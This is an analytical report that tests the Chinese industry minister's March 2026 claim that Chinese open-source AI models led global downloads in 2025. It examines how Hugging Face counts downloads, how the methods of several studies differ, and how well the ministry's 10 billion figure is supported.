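# China's claim to lead the world in open-source AI model downloads

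## What did China's industry minister claim in March 2026?

On 5 March 2026 Li Lecheng, China's minister of industry and information technology, told reporters in Beijing that open-source AI models from Chinese companies had ranked first in the world in downloads in 2025. An AI model is software trained on large amounts of data to do things like write text, answer questions or recognise images. Officials and journalists usually call a model "open-source" when its developer lets anyone download it and run it on their own machines. Chinese companies including Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI release models this way. People download the files from hosting platforms, chiefly the US-based Hugging Face and, in China, ModelScope, which Alibaba co-founded. Any ranking by downloads has to start from these platforms' records of download requests.

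Li Lecheng spoke on the opening day of the annual session of the National People's Congress, China's legislature. Premier Li Qiang delivered the government work report, which reviews the past year and sets out plans for the next, at the Great Hall of the People that day, according to Xinhua's *China's national legislature opens annual session* (2026). During the session, ministers also take questions from the press in a corridor of the Hall known as the 部长通道 ("Ministers' Passage" or "Ministers' Corridor"). *“部长通道”释放积极政策信号* (董, 2026), a *China Securities Journal* report, lists three ministers in the first round: Yin Hejun for science and technology, Li Lecheng, and Zhang Yuzhuo, whose commission supervises the central government's companies. Li Lecheng's ministry, MIIT, makes industrial policy and regulates telecommunications and software. Its job includes promoting the AI industry, so he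 was in effect reporting on his own ministry's work.

### The wording

The fullest account of Li's remarks is in 中国电子报 (2026) (*China Electronics News*), MIIT's own newspaper. Li named three bright spots in the country's AI industry, starting with the models. The passage translates roughly as follows: last year, the open-source large models released by Chinese companies ranked first in the world by downloads, which greatly lowered the threshold for using AI, cut the cost and spread the benefits more widely; and domestic open-source large models lead the global open-source ecosystem. This is a journalist's write-up, not a transcript, so Li may have said more. But 董's version matches it almost word for word, except that it omits the claim about leading the global ecosystem.

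Li was fairly clear that the claim covered 2025, that the comparison was with the whole world, and that it concerned open-source large models from companies. Li did not name a platform or a runner-up, or give the number of downloads, the share or the margin. Li also did not explain whether the ranking filters out automated or repeated requests, which can be numerous.

The sentence is also ambiguous in two ways. "Last year" most naturally refers to when the models were downloaded, but it could refer to when they were released. More seriously, "Chinese companies' models ranked first" could mean that Chinese models together were downloaded more than those of any other country, or that the single most downloaded family of models was Chinese. Checking these two claims requires different evidence.

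The English-language reports left out some of this. Xinhua, the state news agency, published a short news item, *China's core AI industry scale tops 1.2 trln yuan in 2025* (2026), and a longer feature, *China's AI ecosystem leads global adoption, powers innovation drive* (2026). The Asia edition of *China Daily* reprinted Xinhua's news item under the headline *Official* (2026). The state broadcaster CGTN (2026) and the car-industry news site Gasgoo, in *Over 300 Humanoid Robot Models Released in China in 2025*, each made their own translation. Hong Kong's public broadcaster, RTHK, covered the same appearance in *AI 'is now at the core of China's industrial strategy'* (2026).

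| Report | What ranked first | Period |
|---|---|---|
| 中国电子报 (Chinese) | Open-source large models from Chinese companies | Last year |
| 董 (Chinese) | Open-source large models from Chinese companies | 2025 |
| Xinhua, news item | China, in downloads of open-source AI models | The past year |
| Xinhua, feature | Chinese tech firms' open-source large AI models | None given |
| CGTN | Chinese open-source large models | Last year |
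| Gasgoo | Open-source large models from Chinese companies | 2025 |
| RTHK | No mention of downloads | – |

The news item differs most from the Chinese wording. "Over the past year", said in March, suggests the previous twelve months, whereas both Chinese reports point to the calendar year 2025. Xinhua also made "China" the subject, which resolves the ambiguity in favour of a comparison between countries. And "AI models" is a broader category than "large models" (大模型), the Chinese term for the big general-purpose systems behind chatbots. Hosting platforms also carry many small models that do one job, such as sorting text, and including them would change the count.

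Li does not name a source in any of these reports. Readers of the feature could easily think he was citing OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests on to many different models, because the next paragraph gives its data. Xinhua added those data. They measure how often developers use a model, not how often it is downloaded, and the overtaking they show happened in February 2026, after the year Li was talking about.

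### The claims around it

Li gave the download ranking in one sentence, among other figures about the AI industry. Li put the core AI industry at more than 1.2 trillion yuan in 2025, which Xinhua converted to about $174 billion, and the number of AI companies at more than 6,200. More than 30% of larger manufacturers were using AI by the end of that year. Chinese companies had also released more than 300 humanoid robots, which Li said was over half the world's total.

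The adoption figure covers only "larger" manufacturers, meaning those with a main business turnover of at least 20 million yuan a year. CGTN omitted this threshold when it reported that over 30% of manufacturing firms had adopted AI. The "over" figures are also minimums, which officials do not always update. In December 2026, *我国人工智能核心产业规模超1.2万亿元* (王, 孙 and 杜, 2026) reported more than 6,600 companies and more than 400 humanoid robots, but still put adoption among larger manufacturers at "over 30%" and the industry's worth at "over 1.2 trillion yuan".

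The download claim, however, gives only a rank, while the others each give a number. It is also harder for the ministry to establish on its own. MIIT can survey Chinese factories, but to rank model downloads worldwide it needs data from the platforms, the most important of which is American.

Li's closing words about the open-source ecosystem resembled a claim the premier had made to the Congress. The English text of the Chinese government's *Report on the Work of the Government* says that large models made in China "spearheaded the development of the global open-source AI ecosystem". The non-final English version, the Chinese government's *2026 Government Work Report* (2026), has the same wording. The claim comes at the end of a list of national achievements in 2025, after the launch of the Tianwen-2 space probe, the start of work on a hydropower project on the lower Yarlung Zangbo and the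 commissioning of the aircraft carrier *Fujian*. The Congress approved the report on 12 March, according to Xinhua's *Full text* (2026). The government also promised to support open-source AI communities in the year ahead, as part of its AI Plus programme.

The premier's sentence does not mention downloads. Leading an ecosystem could mean having the models that people download most, the models that other developers build on, or the technical ideas that spread. Yin Hejun was no more specific in the Ministers' Passage, where he told reporters that Chinese open-source large models lead the world, according to 傅苏颖's report on the same page of the *China Securities Journal*. *我国开源大模型领跑全球* (胡 and 顾, 2026) reports that Yin used the same phrase at a press conference on 29 September. Of the 5 March statements, data could confirm or refute only industry minister Li's, because it ties the general boast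 to downloads, which platforms record.

### What "open-source" means here

A model consists mostly of numbers, called parameters or weights, and a large model has hundreds of billions of them or more. Training adjusts the weights until the model's output fits the data, so the finished weights hold what the model has learned. Anyone with the weights file and a powerful enough computer can run the model without sending data to its developer, which is a good part of the appeal for companies with confidential records.

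They can also train the model further on their own data. The result is called a derivative model, and the original is called the base model. Sea-Lion V4, a model for Southeast Asian languages released in Singapore at the end of 2025, is a derivative of Alibaba's Qwen (人民日报, *国产大模型引领全球开源生态 累计下载量突破100亿次*, 2026). By March 2026, Qwen had more than 100,000 derivatives on Hugging Face, according to *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for the commission that advises the US Congress on economic and security relations with China. Derivatives make it less clear what counts as a "Chinese model". A count based on developers' headquarters would credit a download of Sea-Lion to Singapore, although Alibaba did most of the training.

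In ordinary software, "open source" means that the programmers have published the human-readable code, so other programmers can rebuild the program. The term doesn't carry over neatly to AI, because a model's behaviour depends on its weights and training data at least as much as on its code. In October 2024 the Open Source Initiative, the non-profit that maintains the standard definition for software, published one for AI. *开源大模型DeepSeek 实现三个“首次”* (2025), a Chinese policy brief from April of that year, summarised its requirements. The developer must release the complete code for training and running the model, make the parameters public, and disclose where the training data came from and how it obtained and processed them. These requirements are meant to let outsiders reproduce the model.

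Everyday usage of "open source" is far looser than that standard. People's Daily, the Communist Party's newspaper, introduced Kimi K3.1 Pro, which Moonshot released in November 2026, as the world's largest open-source model by number of parameters. It reported that Moonshot had published the complete weights, but the Initiative also requires the code and information about the model's data. The newspaper's reporter told readers that, for models, "open source" mostly means open weights. Luong says most Chinese developers publish source code along with the weights, but does not list training data among the things they release.

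China Services Info's *China leads global AI development with its open weight models* reports that Wang Jian, the founder of Alibaba's cloud business, made the same correction in March 2026. Wang did not mean it as a concession. He argued that a company that opens its weights gives away the computing power and even the electricity that went into training, which he considers a bigger gift than code. Wang is judging how much a release is worth to its users, while the Open Source Initiative's test, which weights alone do not meet, is about whether outsiders can inspect and rebuild what they received.

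One practical reason for using "open source" loosely is that people need only the weights to run and adapt a model, and very few could afford to repeat the training even if they had all the data. The American company Meta has also long described its Llama models as open source on much the same basis. A download ranking that kept to the strict definition would exclude nearly all the best-known models from both countries, so it seems fair to read Li's claim as one about open-weight models.

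### Which counts were public on 5 March

At least two relevant counts had been published when Li spoke. *From open source to global solutions* (Wei, 2026), a *People's Daily* article of 19 January 2026, cited a study by the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and Hugging Face that compared countries' shares of downloads. A day later, China Daily (2026) published the Qwen team's count of Qwen downloads on Hugging Face. Li's sentence could be based on either. The first would support the reading about countries, and the second the reading about a single family of models. MIIT may also have made its own count without publishing it.

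Other counts that people now attach to the claim came later:

- On 17 March Hugging Face (2026) published its spring report on the state of open source.
- On 28 April CGTN (2026) reported a worldwide total of more than 10 billion downloads for Chinese models, summed over all years.
- On 20 July MIIT's chief engineer, Wang Weiming, gave the 10 billion total at a press conference, which 陈 (2026), in *工信部：人工智能开源大模型全球累计下载量突破100亿次*, covered.
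- On 15 August a new count for Alibaba's models appeared in Rai (2026), in *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google*.

Li did not give a source for his claim, but Chinese media have since supplied one. On 31 July, the state broadcaster's finance channel, in 央视财经's *破100亿次！中国开源模型下载量全球第一* (2026), based "first in the world" on the spring report of the largest open-model platform. Four days later, 人民邮电报's *人工智能技术产业迎来爆发式增长* (2026) put MIIT's 10 billion total beside a Chinese share that it credited to Hugging Face. Readers who see the claim in this form will probably assume that the minister was relying on the spring report, but Hugging Face published it twelve days after he spoke.

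## How is a model download counted?

Hugging Face raises a model's public download count when its servers log a request for one particular file in the model's folder. The request can be automated, and it need not transfer the model itself. Researchers who compare countries start from these records, then decide which requests to keep, which models to include and which country to credit. Estimates vary widely with these decisions. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) puts China's share of recent downloads at 17%, while *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) puts it at more than half.

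### From request to counter

To download a model, a programmer usually writes a line of code that names it, and a software library fetches its files from Hugging Face. A model can have dozens of files, because developers split large sets of weights into pieces and often publish them in several formats. If each file counted as a download, fetching one model could add dozens to its total.

To avoid this, Hugging Face counts only requests for designated "query files", according to its *Models Download Stats*. The usual query file is config.json, a small text file that describes the model's structure. Most programs read it before they load the weights. Any request for it counts as a download, whether it is a GET request, which fetches the file, or a HEAD request, which fetches only details such as its size and version.

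When a program first loads a model, the library saves the files in a cache on the computer's disk so that it doesn't have to download them again. On later loads, it normally still contacts Hugging Face to check for a newer version, and falls back on the saved files if no answer arrives in time, according to Hugging Face's *Hub Python Library documentation*. This check is a HEAD request, which can count as a download, so a program that restarts every morning can add a download a day while running from the same saved copy. If its owner switches on the offline mode described in Hugging Face's *Environment variables*, the library makes no calls to Hugging Face, and the program could run for years without adding to the count.

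The rule sometimes produces odd counts. Each file in GGUF, a format popular for running compressed models on personal computers, counts separately, so copying a whole folder of them adds several downloads at once. A reply in the Hugging Face forum thread *Why is the monthly download count for my uploaded models still showing zero?* explained that a model can stay at zero if its users' software never requests a query file. In another thread, *How are downloads calculated for a model in the hub?*, the user jodiak reported about 11 downloads of a private model that jodiak had only viewed on its web page. The reply confirmed that the platform's demonstration tool loaded models in the background, which at that time raised the counter.

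Hugging Face's public download count for models does not merge repeated requests from the same user, according to its *Publisher Analytics*. But for datasets, it counts all the files that one IP address requests within five minutes as a single download, according to its *Datasets Download Stats*.

For each model, the public can see downloads over the last 30 days and an all-time total. Anyone who wants a history has to save the numbers regularly or get older records from Hugging Face. Even the all-time total can fall. In June 2026 a developer who tracks it reported, in *downloadsAllTime decreasing day-over-day for multiple public models*, that the total for Alibaba's Qwen3.5-4B had dropped from 19.7 million to 18.0 million in five days, and that DeepSeek-V4-Pro's had dropped 10%. Hugging Face replied that this was a known issue and that it was working on it, but gave no cause. These drops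 are a problem for anyone who estimates new downloads by subtracting one day's total from the next.

### Automated tests and repeated requests

Programmers often run automatic tests each time they change their software. If the software runs AI models, the tests need a model, and a small one will usually do. Longpre and colleagues give the example of vLLM, a widely used program for running language models on servers. Its tests downloaded OPT-125M, a small model that Meta released in 2022 and that few people had any other use for.

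*Keeping vLLM Production Quality* (Luu, 2026) describes hundreds of test runs a day, each with hundreds of jobs. If every job requested a model from Hugging Face, vLLM alone could add tens of thousands of downloads a day. But its engineers found the transfers slow and expensive, so they now download each model once to storage shared by a group of machines. The same amount of testing can therefore produce many downloads or hardly any, depending on how engineers set up the storage.

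A model's download count can differ greatly from how much it is used. In a hypothetical case, a test server that downloads a small model 50 times a day for 30 days adds 1,500 downloads, while a bank that downloads a model once and runs it offline to answer questions from a million customers adds one.

| Invented case, over 30 days | Raw requests | One per user per day | Customers served |
|---|---|---|---|
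| Test server | 1,500 | 30 | 0 |
| Bank | 1 | 1 | 1,000,000 |

One form of deduplication counts at most one download per user per day. This reduces the ratio of the test server's downloads to the bank's from 1,500:1 to 30:1. It can't put the bank ahead, because the request log doesn't show what happened to the bank's copy after it was downloaded.

Longpre and colleagues use deduplicated figures from Hugging Face's internal records. A revised version of the study, *Economies of Open Intelligence*, specifies a limit of one download per user per model per day. It counts repeat downloads on different days because they may indicate continued use. That is reasonable, although a test server can also download the same model every day.

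Neither version explains how Hugging Face recognises a user. In the detailed logs it sells to publishers, Hugging Face identifies people by account if they have logged in and by internet address if they haven't. If the study's figures rely on the same method, 50 temporary cloud machines with different addresses could be counted as 50 users, and an office of 500 people behind one address could be counted as one.

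Lambert and Brand count every request but partly correct the totals. For the period up to 10 July 2025, they used historical data from Hugging Face for six leading developers and filtered out days on which a model's downloads were far outside their normal range. From August 2025, they add each month's unfiltered increase to the filtered total. By their count, China overtook the United States in late July 2025, so the data for nearly the whole period of its lead are unfiltered. The change applies to every country's models and needn't favour China, but a burst of automated requests for a small Qwen model would now stay in the count.

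The difference between raw and deduplicated counts is probably large. Lambert and Brand counted 2.04 billion downloads for roughly 1,500 models by March 2026, while Longpre and colleagues counted 2.2 billion for 851,000 models up to August 2025. Downloads were growing fast, so the later end date must explain some of the discrepancy, but it seems unlikely to explain all of it.

### Which models are in the count

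Longpre and colleagues include models of every kind, including those that write text, generate images, recognise speech or sort documents. Many are embedding models, which turn text or images into lists of numbers so that a search engine can compare them. In the study's sample of the most popular models, text generation accounted for only about 20% of downloads in 2025.

Lambert and Brand track only models that take in and produce text and were released since ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. They exclude embedding models and image generators, arguing that small, specialised models can dominate the download figures while mattering little to the progress of the technology. This brings their count closer to the claim made by the minister, Li Lecheng, who referred to "large models". But models with fewer than 10 billion parameters still account for about three quarters of the downloads they track.

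Another choice is whether to set a minimum number of downloads. Longpre and colleagues exclude every model with fewer than 200 total downloads, which removes more than half of the 1.88 million models on the platform. The remaining models account for 97.6% of all downloads, so this filter can hardly change a country's share.

The age limit matters far more. In their main analysis, Longpre and colleagues count a download only if the model was less than a year old at the time, a rule they call a "rolling window". They argue that old software keeps loading old models automatically, long after people have stopped choosing them. Under this rule, the invented test server would add nothing if its model dated from 2022.

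The rule also excludes some real use. A company may still run its search engine on a five-year-old embedding model, and Hugging Face notes that models with only hundreds of millions of parameters support search, tagging and document processing. Google's BERT and OpenAI's CLIP, two of the old models that software still requests most, are American, so the rule mainly helps newcomers, including Chinese developers. The revised *Economies of Open Intelligence* compares results with no age limit and with a six-month limit. The limit makes old models much less prominent and recent shifts sharper, but the main trends keep their direction.

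### Which country gets the credit

A download of a derivative such as Sea-Lion can be credited to the uploader or to the developer of the base model. Longpre and colleagues use both approaches. For their charts of shares over time, they trace each model back through its listed parents to a model with no known parent, and credit that model's developer. If a model lists several parents, they follow the first. If it lists none, they credit the uploader.

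Their 17% figure seems to credit uploaders instead. Lmstudio-community ranks first in the accompanying list of developers, with 16.4% of downloads. This group mostly repackages other developers' models to run on ordinary computers.

Suppose that a German company uploads a compressed version of one of Alibaba's Qwen models, and people download it 10,000 times. Those downloads count for Germany if they are credited to the uploader, and for China if they are credited to the developer of the base model. If a private individual uploaded the version instead, Longpre and colleagues' uploader ranking would assign the downloads to no country. Lambert and Brand's totals probably exclude such downloads, because the list covers the main releases of known developers and not other people's repackaged copies.

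Crediting a derivative's downloads to its base model can also lower China's count. DeepSeek made DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B by training Meta's Llama on the output of its own R1 model, and it had 4.6 million downloads by 23 May 2026, according to Lambert and Brand. They count it as Chinese because DeepSeek released it, but crediting the base model would make it American. Qwen has so many derivatives, though, that crediting base models probably raises China's total overall.

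Both studies then assign an organisation to the country of its headquarters. This is a poor guide to where the staff live, and the results can be debatable. For example, Lambert and Brand sort developers into the United States, China and Europe, and place Hugging Face's own SmolLM models under Europe, although the company is based in the US.

Longpre and colleagues looked up each organisation's headquarters by hand. They put individuals, whom they didn't try to locate for privacy reasons, in one separate category and international and online groups in another. These two categories made up 57.6% of downloads in the ranking for August 2024 to August 2025, so China's 17.1% of all downloads is about 40% of those the study assigned to a country. Lambert and Brand have no such categories, which is one reason their Chinese share is much higher.

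| | Longpre and colleagues | Lambert and Brand |
|---|---|---|
| Period | June 2020 to August 2025 | November 2023 to March 2026 |
| Models | 851,000, of all kinds | About 1,500 language models |
| Repeated requests | One per user per model per day | All count, with spikes filtered out until July 2025 |
| Age limit | One year in the main analysis | None, but only models released since ChatGPT |
| Credit | Uploader or base model, depending on the chart | Releasing organisation |
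| Country | Headquarters, with no country for individuals and online groups | Headquarters, in three regions |

Longpre and colleagues also run a public dashboard, but it uses the raw public counts, so its figures differ slightly from those in the paper.

### What the counts leave out

Both studies rely on Hugging Face, but people can get the same models elsewhere, most importantly from ModelScope. *Global Value and Practical Exploration of the AI Open Source Ecosystem* (Dai, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a report from ModelScope itself, gives the platform's size as more than 25 million users and 170,000 models. Hugging Face had 13 million users in 2025 and over 2 million models. The two companies may not define a user in the same way, but ModelScope is clearly too big to ignore. Adding its downloads to Hugging Face's would make sense only if both platforms counted them the same way.

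The count can also miss people who use a model through a cloud company. The company can download the model once, keep its own copy and rent out access to thousands of customers, none of whom contact Hugging Face. Some organisations also use mirrors, which are sites that offer the same files from another address. *Use mirror to download models and datasets*, from the AI software library MindNLP, explains that users can switch to a mirror by changing a single setting, after which the library sends its requests there. Those requests can still count if the mirror passes them on to Hugging Face, but not if it answers from its own copy.

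Longpre and colleagues' download history also leaves out models that developers deleted or made private before the researchers collected the data, so those models' downloads are missing from earlier years too.

The public counts also omit the downloader's location. In these studies, a "Chinese download" means a download of a Chinese model by someone anywhere in the world. Hugging Face records the country each request comes from, but it offers these logs only as a paid extra, and only to organisations that want data on their own models. Alibaba, for example, could buy location data for Qwen's downloads but not for Llama's. In its spring report, Hugging Face observed that people typically use models from their own region most, so knowing where downloaders are would be important for interpreting any Chinese lead.

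Many of those users can't reach Hugging Face directly. Matsakis (2023) reported in *Open-source AI firm Hugging Face confirms ‘regrettable accessibility issues’ in China* that the company confirmed the problem in October 2023, after China had blocked the site. A spokesperson said the company could do little against government regulations. Around the same time, L-Squared wrote in *Hugging Face Blocked! “Self-Castrating” China’s ML Development + Jordan at APEC* that people in China needed a virtual private network (VPN), which routes traffic through another location, to open the site.

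More recent evidence is scarcer. A reply in the forum thread *Hf.space has been blocked in China*, online by March 2026, says the main site was still blocked. It adds that users had recently lost access to hf.space, where developers host demos, though nobody had yet published formal measurements of that block.

China's block on Hugging Face probably makes the site's figures understate how often people download Chinese models, since developers in mainland China have good reason to use ModelScope or a mirror instead. The block also makes the location data less reliable, because someone in Shanghai who connects through a VPN server in Singapore will appear to be in Singapore.

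## Do the published counts support the claim?

The published counts support the claim, at least for Hugging Face. Four counts cover all or most of 2025, and in each of them Chinese models received more downloads than those of any other country. Their lead over American models ranges from 8% more downloads to nearly twice as many, depending on the count.

### Four counts of roughly the same year

China's lead is narrowest in the deduplicated count by Longpre and colleagues. For models created between August 2024 and August 2025, they put China's share of downloads at 17.1% and the American share at 15.8%. China had never been ahead before. Over the whole period since June 2020, the United States still led 27.5% to 6.3%.

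China's lead of 1.3 percentage points is too small to prove much. The data give no country for 57.6% of downloads, and the order would reverse if somewhat more of these belonged to American uploaders than to Chinese ones. The authors recommend their data for broad trends rather than precise figures. The count also stops in August, so it misses the last four months of the year the minister, Li Lecheng, was describing.

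The Decoder's *China wins the open model race and the price to pay goes beyond economics* then attributed a much bigger lead to the same study, reporting that China had 44.2% of downloads of new models in 2025 and the US 27.9%. These numbers almost certainly come from the study's public dashboard, not the paper. Praas, Balland and Ríos (2025), in *Chinese developers account for over 45% of top open-model public downloads*, took a nearly identical figure from the dashboard and warned that its data include repeated downloads by the same user.

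The totals also suggest that The Decoder's table and the paper use different data. The table shows 2.7 billion Chinese and 1.7 billion American downloads for 2025 alone, which together are twice the total in the paper's deduplicated records for all countries over five years. The article also quotes the paper's finding that DeepSeek and Qwen had 14% of downloads. Subtracting this from 44% would not give the share of other Chinese developers, because the two percentages come from different data.

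The third count is Hugging Face's own. Its spring report of March 2026 gave Chinese models 41% of downloads over the past year, which it called a plurality (the largest share, but less than half). The report's text doesn't give an American share. The news aggregator daily.dev gives one of 36.5% in *China is winning the open source AI race*, a summary that credits Hugging Face's data and gives the period as February 2025 to February 2026. That figure may come from the chart Hugging Face published beside the passage, but until someone confirms this, it is second-hand.

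Hugging Face also wrote that China had passed the US in "overall downloads", without defining the term. If it meant all downloads since records began, the claim is hard to reconcile with the all-time shares in *Economies of Open Intelligence*, because China would have had to close, in about half a year, a gap of 21 percentage points that had built up over five years. Hugging Face probably meant something narrower, such as the total for the past year.

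### The year before Li spoke

The fourth count, by Lambert and Brand, covers only recent language models, so it comes closest to Li's "large models". By March 2026 they had counted 1.15 billion downloads of Chinese models, 723 million of American ones and 163 million of European ones.

These are running totals that go back to November 2023, whereas Li was talking about one year. The report also gives totals for March 2025, and subtracting those leaves the downloads in between.

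| Downloads, in millions | By March 2025 | By March 2026 | Increase | Share of increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 97 | 1,150 | 1,053 | 62% |
| United States | 177 | 723 | 546 | 32% |
| Europe | 65 | 163 | 98 | 6% |

Lambert and Brand date each total to the first of the month, so the increase covers 1 March 2025 to 28 February 2026. This period almost exactly matches "the past year" in Xinhua's English version of Li's remarks. Chinese models accounted for about 62% of the downloads in that period.

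The Chinese reports of Li's remarks point to calendar year 2025 instead, when the share was probably lower. That period excludes January and February 2026, when downloads of Chinese models were very high, and includes January and February 2025, when American models were still well ahead in total.

But the order would not change. By Lambert and Brand's count, China's running total was behind America's until late July 2025 and ahead of it from then on, so China must have had more downloads than the US during the year. It must also have been getting more downloads than the US for some time before late July, because it had a deficit to make up. Between the start of March and the end of July, China went from 80 million behind to 23 million ahead.

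China's move into first place was also the second change of leader in under three years. According to Lambert and Brand, Europe led first after ChatGPT's release, entirely because of two models from the French company Mistral, and then Meta's Llama 3 put the US in front. In each period the leading region had more than half of all downloads. So China's 62% share is large but not unusual for a leader, and the earlier leads didn't last.

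### Why China's share ranges from 17% to 62%

Most of the spread in China's reported share comes from counts using different totals. Dividing China's share by America's from the same count removes that problem, because both are shares of the same total.

| Count | Period | China | US | China ÷ US |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longpre and colleagues, all time | June 2020 to August 2025 | 6.3% | 27.5% | 0.23 |
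| Longpre and colleagues, one year | August 2024 to August 2025 | 17.1% | 15.8% | 1.08 |
| Hugging Face, with daily.dev's US figure | February 2025 to February 2026 | 41% | 36.5% | 1.12 |
| Study's dashboard, via The Decoder | 2025 | 44.2% | 27.9% | 1.58 |
| Lambert and Brand, calculated above | March 2025 to February 2026 | 62% | 32% | 1.93 |

China leads the US by nearly the same proportion in both counts, even though 41% is a much larger share than 17.1%. If Longpre and colleagues had excluded downloads not assigned to a country, they would have found about 40% for China and 37% for the US, close to the figures credited to Hugging Face.

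That resemblance may be a coincidence, because the periods differ and Hugging Face doesn't explain its method. But its count must treat individuals' models differently. According to the same report, individuals and groups without a clear location account for about half of all downloads over the past four years. If China had 41% in the latest year and the US 36.5%, only 22.5% remains for these uploaders and all other countries combined. Hugging Face may have left these uploaders out, or it may have credited their models to whoever made the base model. Hugging Face's *One Year Since the “DeepSeek Moment”* uses the second method in a chart of new models, which places popular derivatives by the location of the base model's developer.

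The dashboard also leaves only 21.1% of downloads unassigned to a country, against 57.6% in the paper, although both come from the same project. Repeated requests are a likely reason. Software on a company's servers may request an official Qwen or Llama model repeatedly. People who run models on their own computers often get them from repackagers such as the LM Studio community, and Praas and colleagues note that those models need downloading only once. Counting every request therefore raises the share of downloads from big companies, which are assigned to a country, and lowers the share from repackagers, which often aren't.

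Lambert and Brand exclude the most, leaving out image generators, embedding models and uploaders without a region. China's 62% is a share of downloads of the main language models from known developers, so it would be wrong to quote it as a share of all downloads on Hugging Face.

China's lead over the US in the table is also larger when repeated requests are counted, at 1.58 to 1 on the dashboard compared with 1.08 to 1 in the paper. Part of the difference must come from timing, since the dashboard includes the autumn of 2025, when China's lead was growing. The rest could be because software reloads Chinese models more often than American ones, which might reflect heavy use or automated tests that happen to use a small Qwen model. Praas and colleagues also mention that some people may download a model many times to raise its count, but they give no evidence of how common this is.

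### Could a change of data have produced the lead?

Lambert and Brand report the widest Chinese lead, but its timing gives reason to be suspicious. China overtook the US in late July 2025, just as their series stopped filtering out abnormal spikes in downloads. At about the same time, the series expanded from six developers to all those on the list.

The wider coverage can't explain the lead, and if anything it helped the US. The original six included the two largest Chinese developers, Alibaba and DeepSeek. Subtracting their downloads from China's total leaves at most about 80 million for the Chinese companies added later. The American companies added later, mainly OpenAI and Nvidia, together had more than 130 million by late March 2026.

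The end of filtering is harder to dismiss. It could have moved the crossover by some weeks, because the gap at the end of July was only 23 million downloads. It probably also exaggerates growth. Lambert and Brand report that Chinese downloads grew 11.9-fold in a year, but they compare a filtered total with a mostly unfiltered one.

The filter seems to have removed a lot of downloads. Lambert and Brand give two totals for the models they track, "over 3 billion" in their description of the data and 2.04 billion in their results. They don't explain the difference, but filtering is the most likely cause. Praas and colleagues found more than 500 million downloads of Meta's Llama 3.1 and 3.2 in 2025 on the dashboard, which doesn't filter out spikes. Lambert and Brand count only 476 million for all Llama models over more than two years.

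If the filter removed more American downloads than Chinese ones in the spring of 2025, and nothing removed the spikes in Chinese downloads that autumn, the calculation above overstates China's downloads relative to America's. The published totals don't show how many downloads the filter removed from each country's total.

Only a very large error would reverse the result, though. China's downloads grew by 507 million more than America's over the year. To bring the two level, spikes would have to account for 48% of all the Chinese downloads and none of the American ones. The most downloaded model in Lambert and Brand's lists, the small Qwen3-VL-2B-Instruct, had 207 million downloads by 23 May 2026. Removing it would still leave China about 300 million ahead.

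Counts that kept the same method throughout are a better test. China leads by a billion downloads on the dashboard, which counts repeated requests throughout 2025, and narrowly in the paper, which removes them throughout its period. Both count a model's downloads only during its first year, a weakness that excludes popular American models from 2023 and early 2024. Lambert and Brand don't apply this limit and still find China ahead. All three counts could be wrong about China's lead, but each would have to err in China's favour for a different reason.

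### A broader claim would be harder to defend

Over the longer period since 2020, the US had more than four times China's share of all downloads (first row of the table above), because Americans released most of the early models that people still download. Even this figure leaves out requests for models that were more than a year old at the time. Including them would give much more weight to the old American models that software loads automatically.

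How well the counts support the claim depends on which models it covers. The claim is better supported for Li's "large models" than for the "AI models" in Xinhua's news item, which include old, small ones such as BERT. The dashboard can show its rankings with or without the age limit. The widely quoted 44.2% uses the limit, so it doesn't show that Chinese models received the most downloads of *all* AI models in 2025.

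Some reports describe Hugging Face's 41% figure more narrowly than Hugging Face does. CGTN called it a share of "large language model downloads", but Hugging Face's text just says "downloads".

### The ministry's 10 billion

MIIT's total of more than 10 billion downloads is far larger than any of these. The ministry's chief engineer, Wang Weiming, announced it on 20 July 2026 at a State Council Information Office briefing on industry in the first half of the year, according to CCTV News' *MIIT Unveils Latest Developments in Computing Power, Humanoid Robots, and Next-Generation Communications* (2026). Global Times' *Global downloads of China's open-source AI models exceed 10 billion* (2026) lists the figure alongside other achievements, including a quantum computer and a brain implant, and gives no platform, starting date or method for the count.

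The other reports don't trace the 10 billion figure to a published count either. CGTN had published it in April, before Wang's briefing. In August, 陈 and 贺 repeated it in MIIT's own newspaper, *China Electronics News*, introducing it only with 据了解 ("it is understood"), though they credited the 41% to Hugging Face. In November, *People's Daily* (人民日报) credited the 10 billion to MIIT data. The figure was still "over 10 billion" seven months after CGTN's report, despite very rapid growth in between, so officials are repeating a milestone rather than updating a count.

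Independent counts on Hugging Face come to much less:

- Lambert and Brand have 1.15 billion downloads of Chinese language models by March 2026.
- The dashboard has 2.7 billion for Chinese models of all kinds in 2025, including repeated requests.
- *Economies of Open Intelligence* has 2.2 billion for all countries together from 2020 to August 2025, without repeated requests.

By a rough estimate, Hugging Face could account for around 4 billion of the 10 billion downloads that CGTN reported in late April. For 2026, Hugging Face counted 2.045 billion downloads of Alibaba's Qwen models up to mid-August, according to CCPIT's *Alibaba's Qwen becomes world's most downloaded open AI model* (2026), a *China Daily* article that China's trade promotion council republished. At a steady rate, that is about 1.1 billion by the end of April. Qwen had about 80% of Chinese downloads in Lambert and Brand's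 count, so all Chinese models together might have had 1.3 or 1.4 billion. Adding the dashboard's 2.7 billion for 2025 gives a total of around 4 billion.

Some of the other 6 billion could be downloads from before 2025 or of models more than a year old, which the dashboard's figure omits. MIIT might also count downloads of derivatives that people outside China made from Chinese models. It almost certainly has access to numbers from Chinese platforms, which none of the independent counts include. ModelScope is the biggest, but 陈 and 贺 also mention a state-level open-source AI community with more than 11 million users and 70,000 models.

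Alibaba's figures give some idea of how much the other platforms add, but reports of them conflict. In August 2026 Alibaba announced more than 3 billion downloads of Qwen. CCPIT's article calls this a cumulative total for all platforms, including ModelScope. If so, and if Qwen also accounts for about 80% of downloads of Chinese models on other platforms, all Chinese models together had under 4 billion by August, and MIIT's figure is far too high. But Rai reported that Qwen had reached 3 billion "in the past six months". That would be nearly twice Hugging Face's count for an average six months of 2026. Scaling up the earlier estimate of 4 billion in the same proportion gives about 7 billion by the end of April, and older downloads could account for much of the rest of MIIT's figure.

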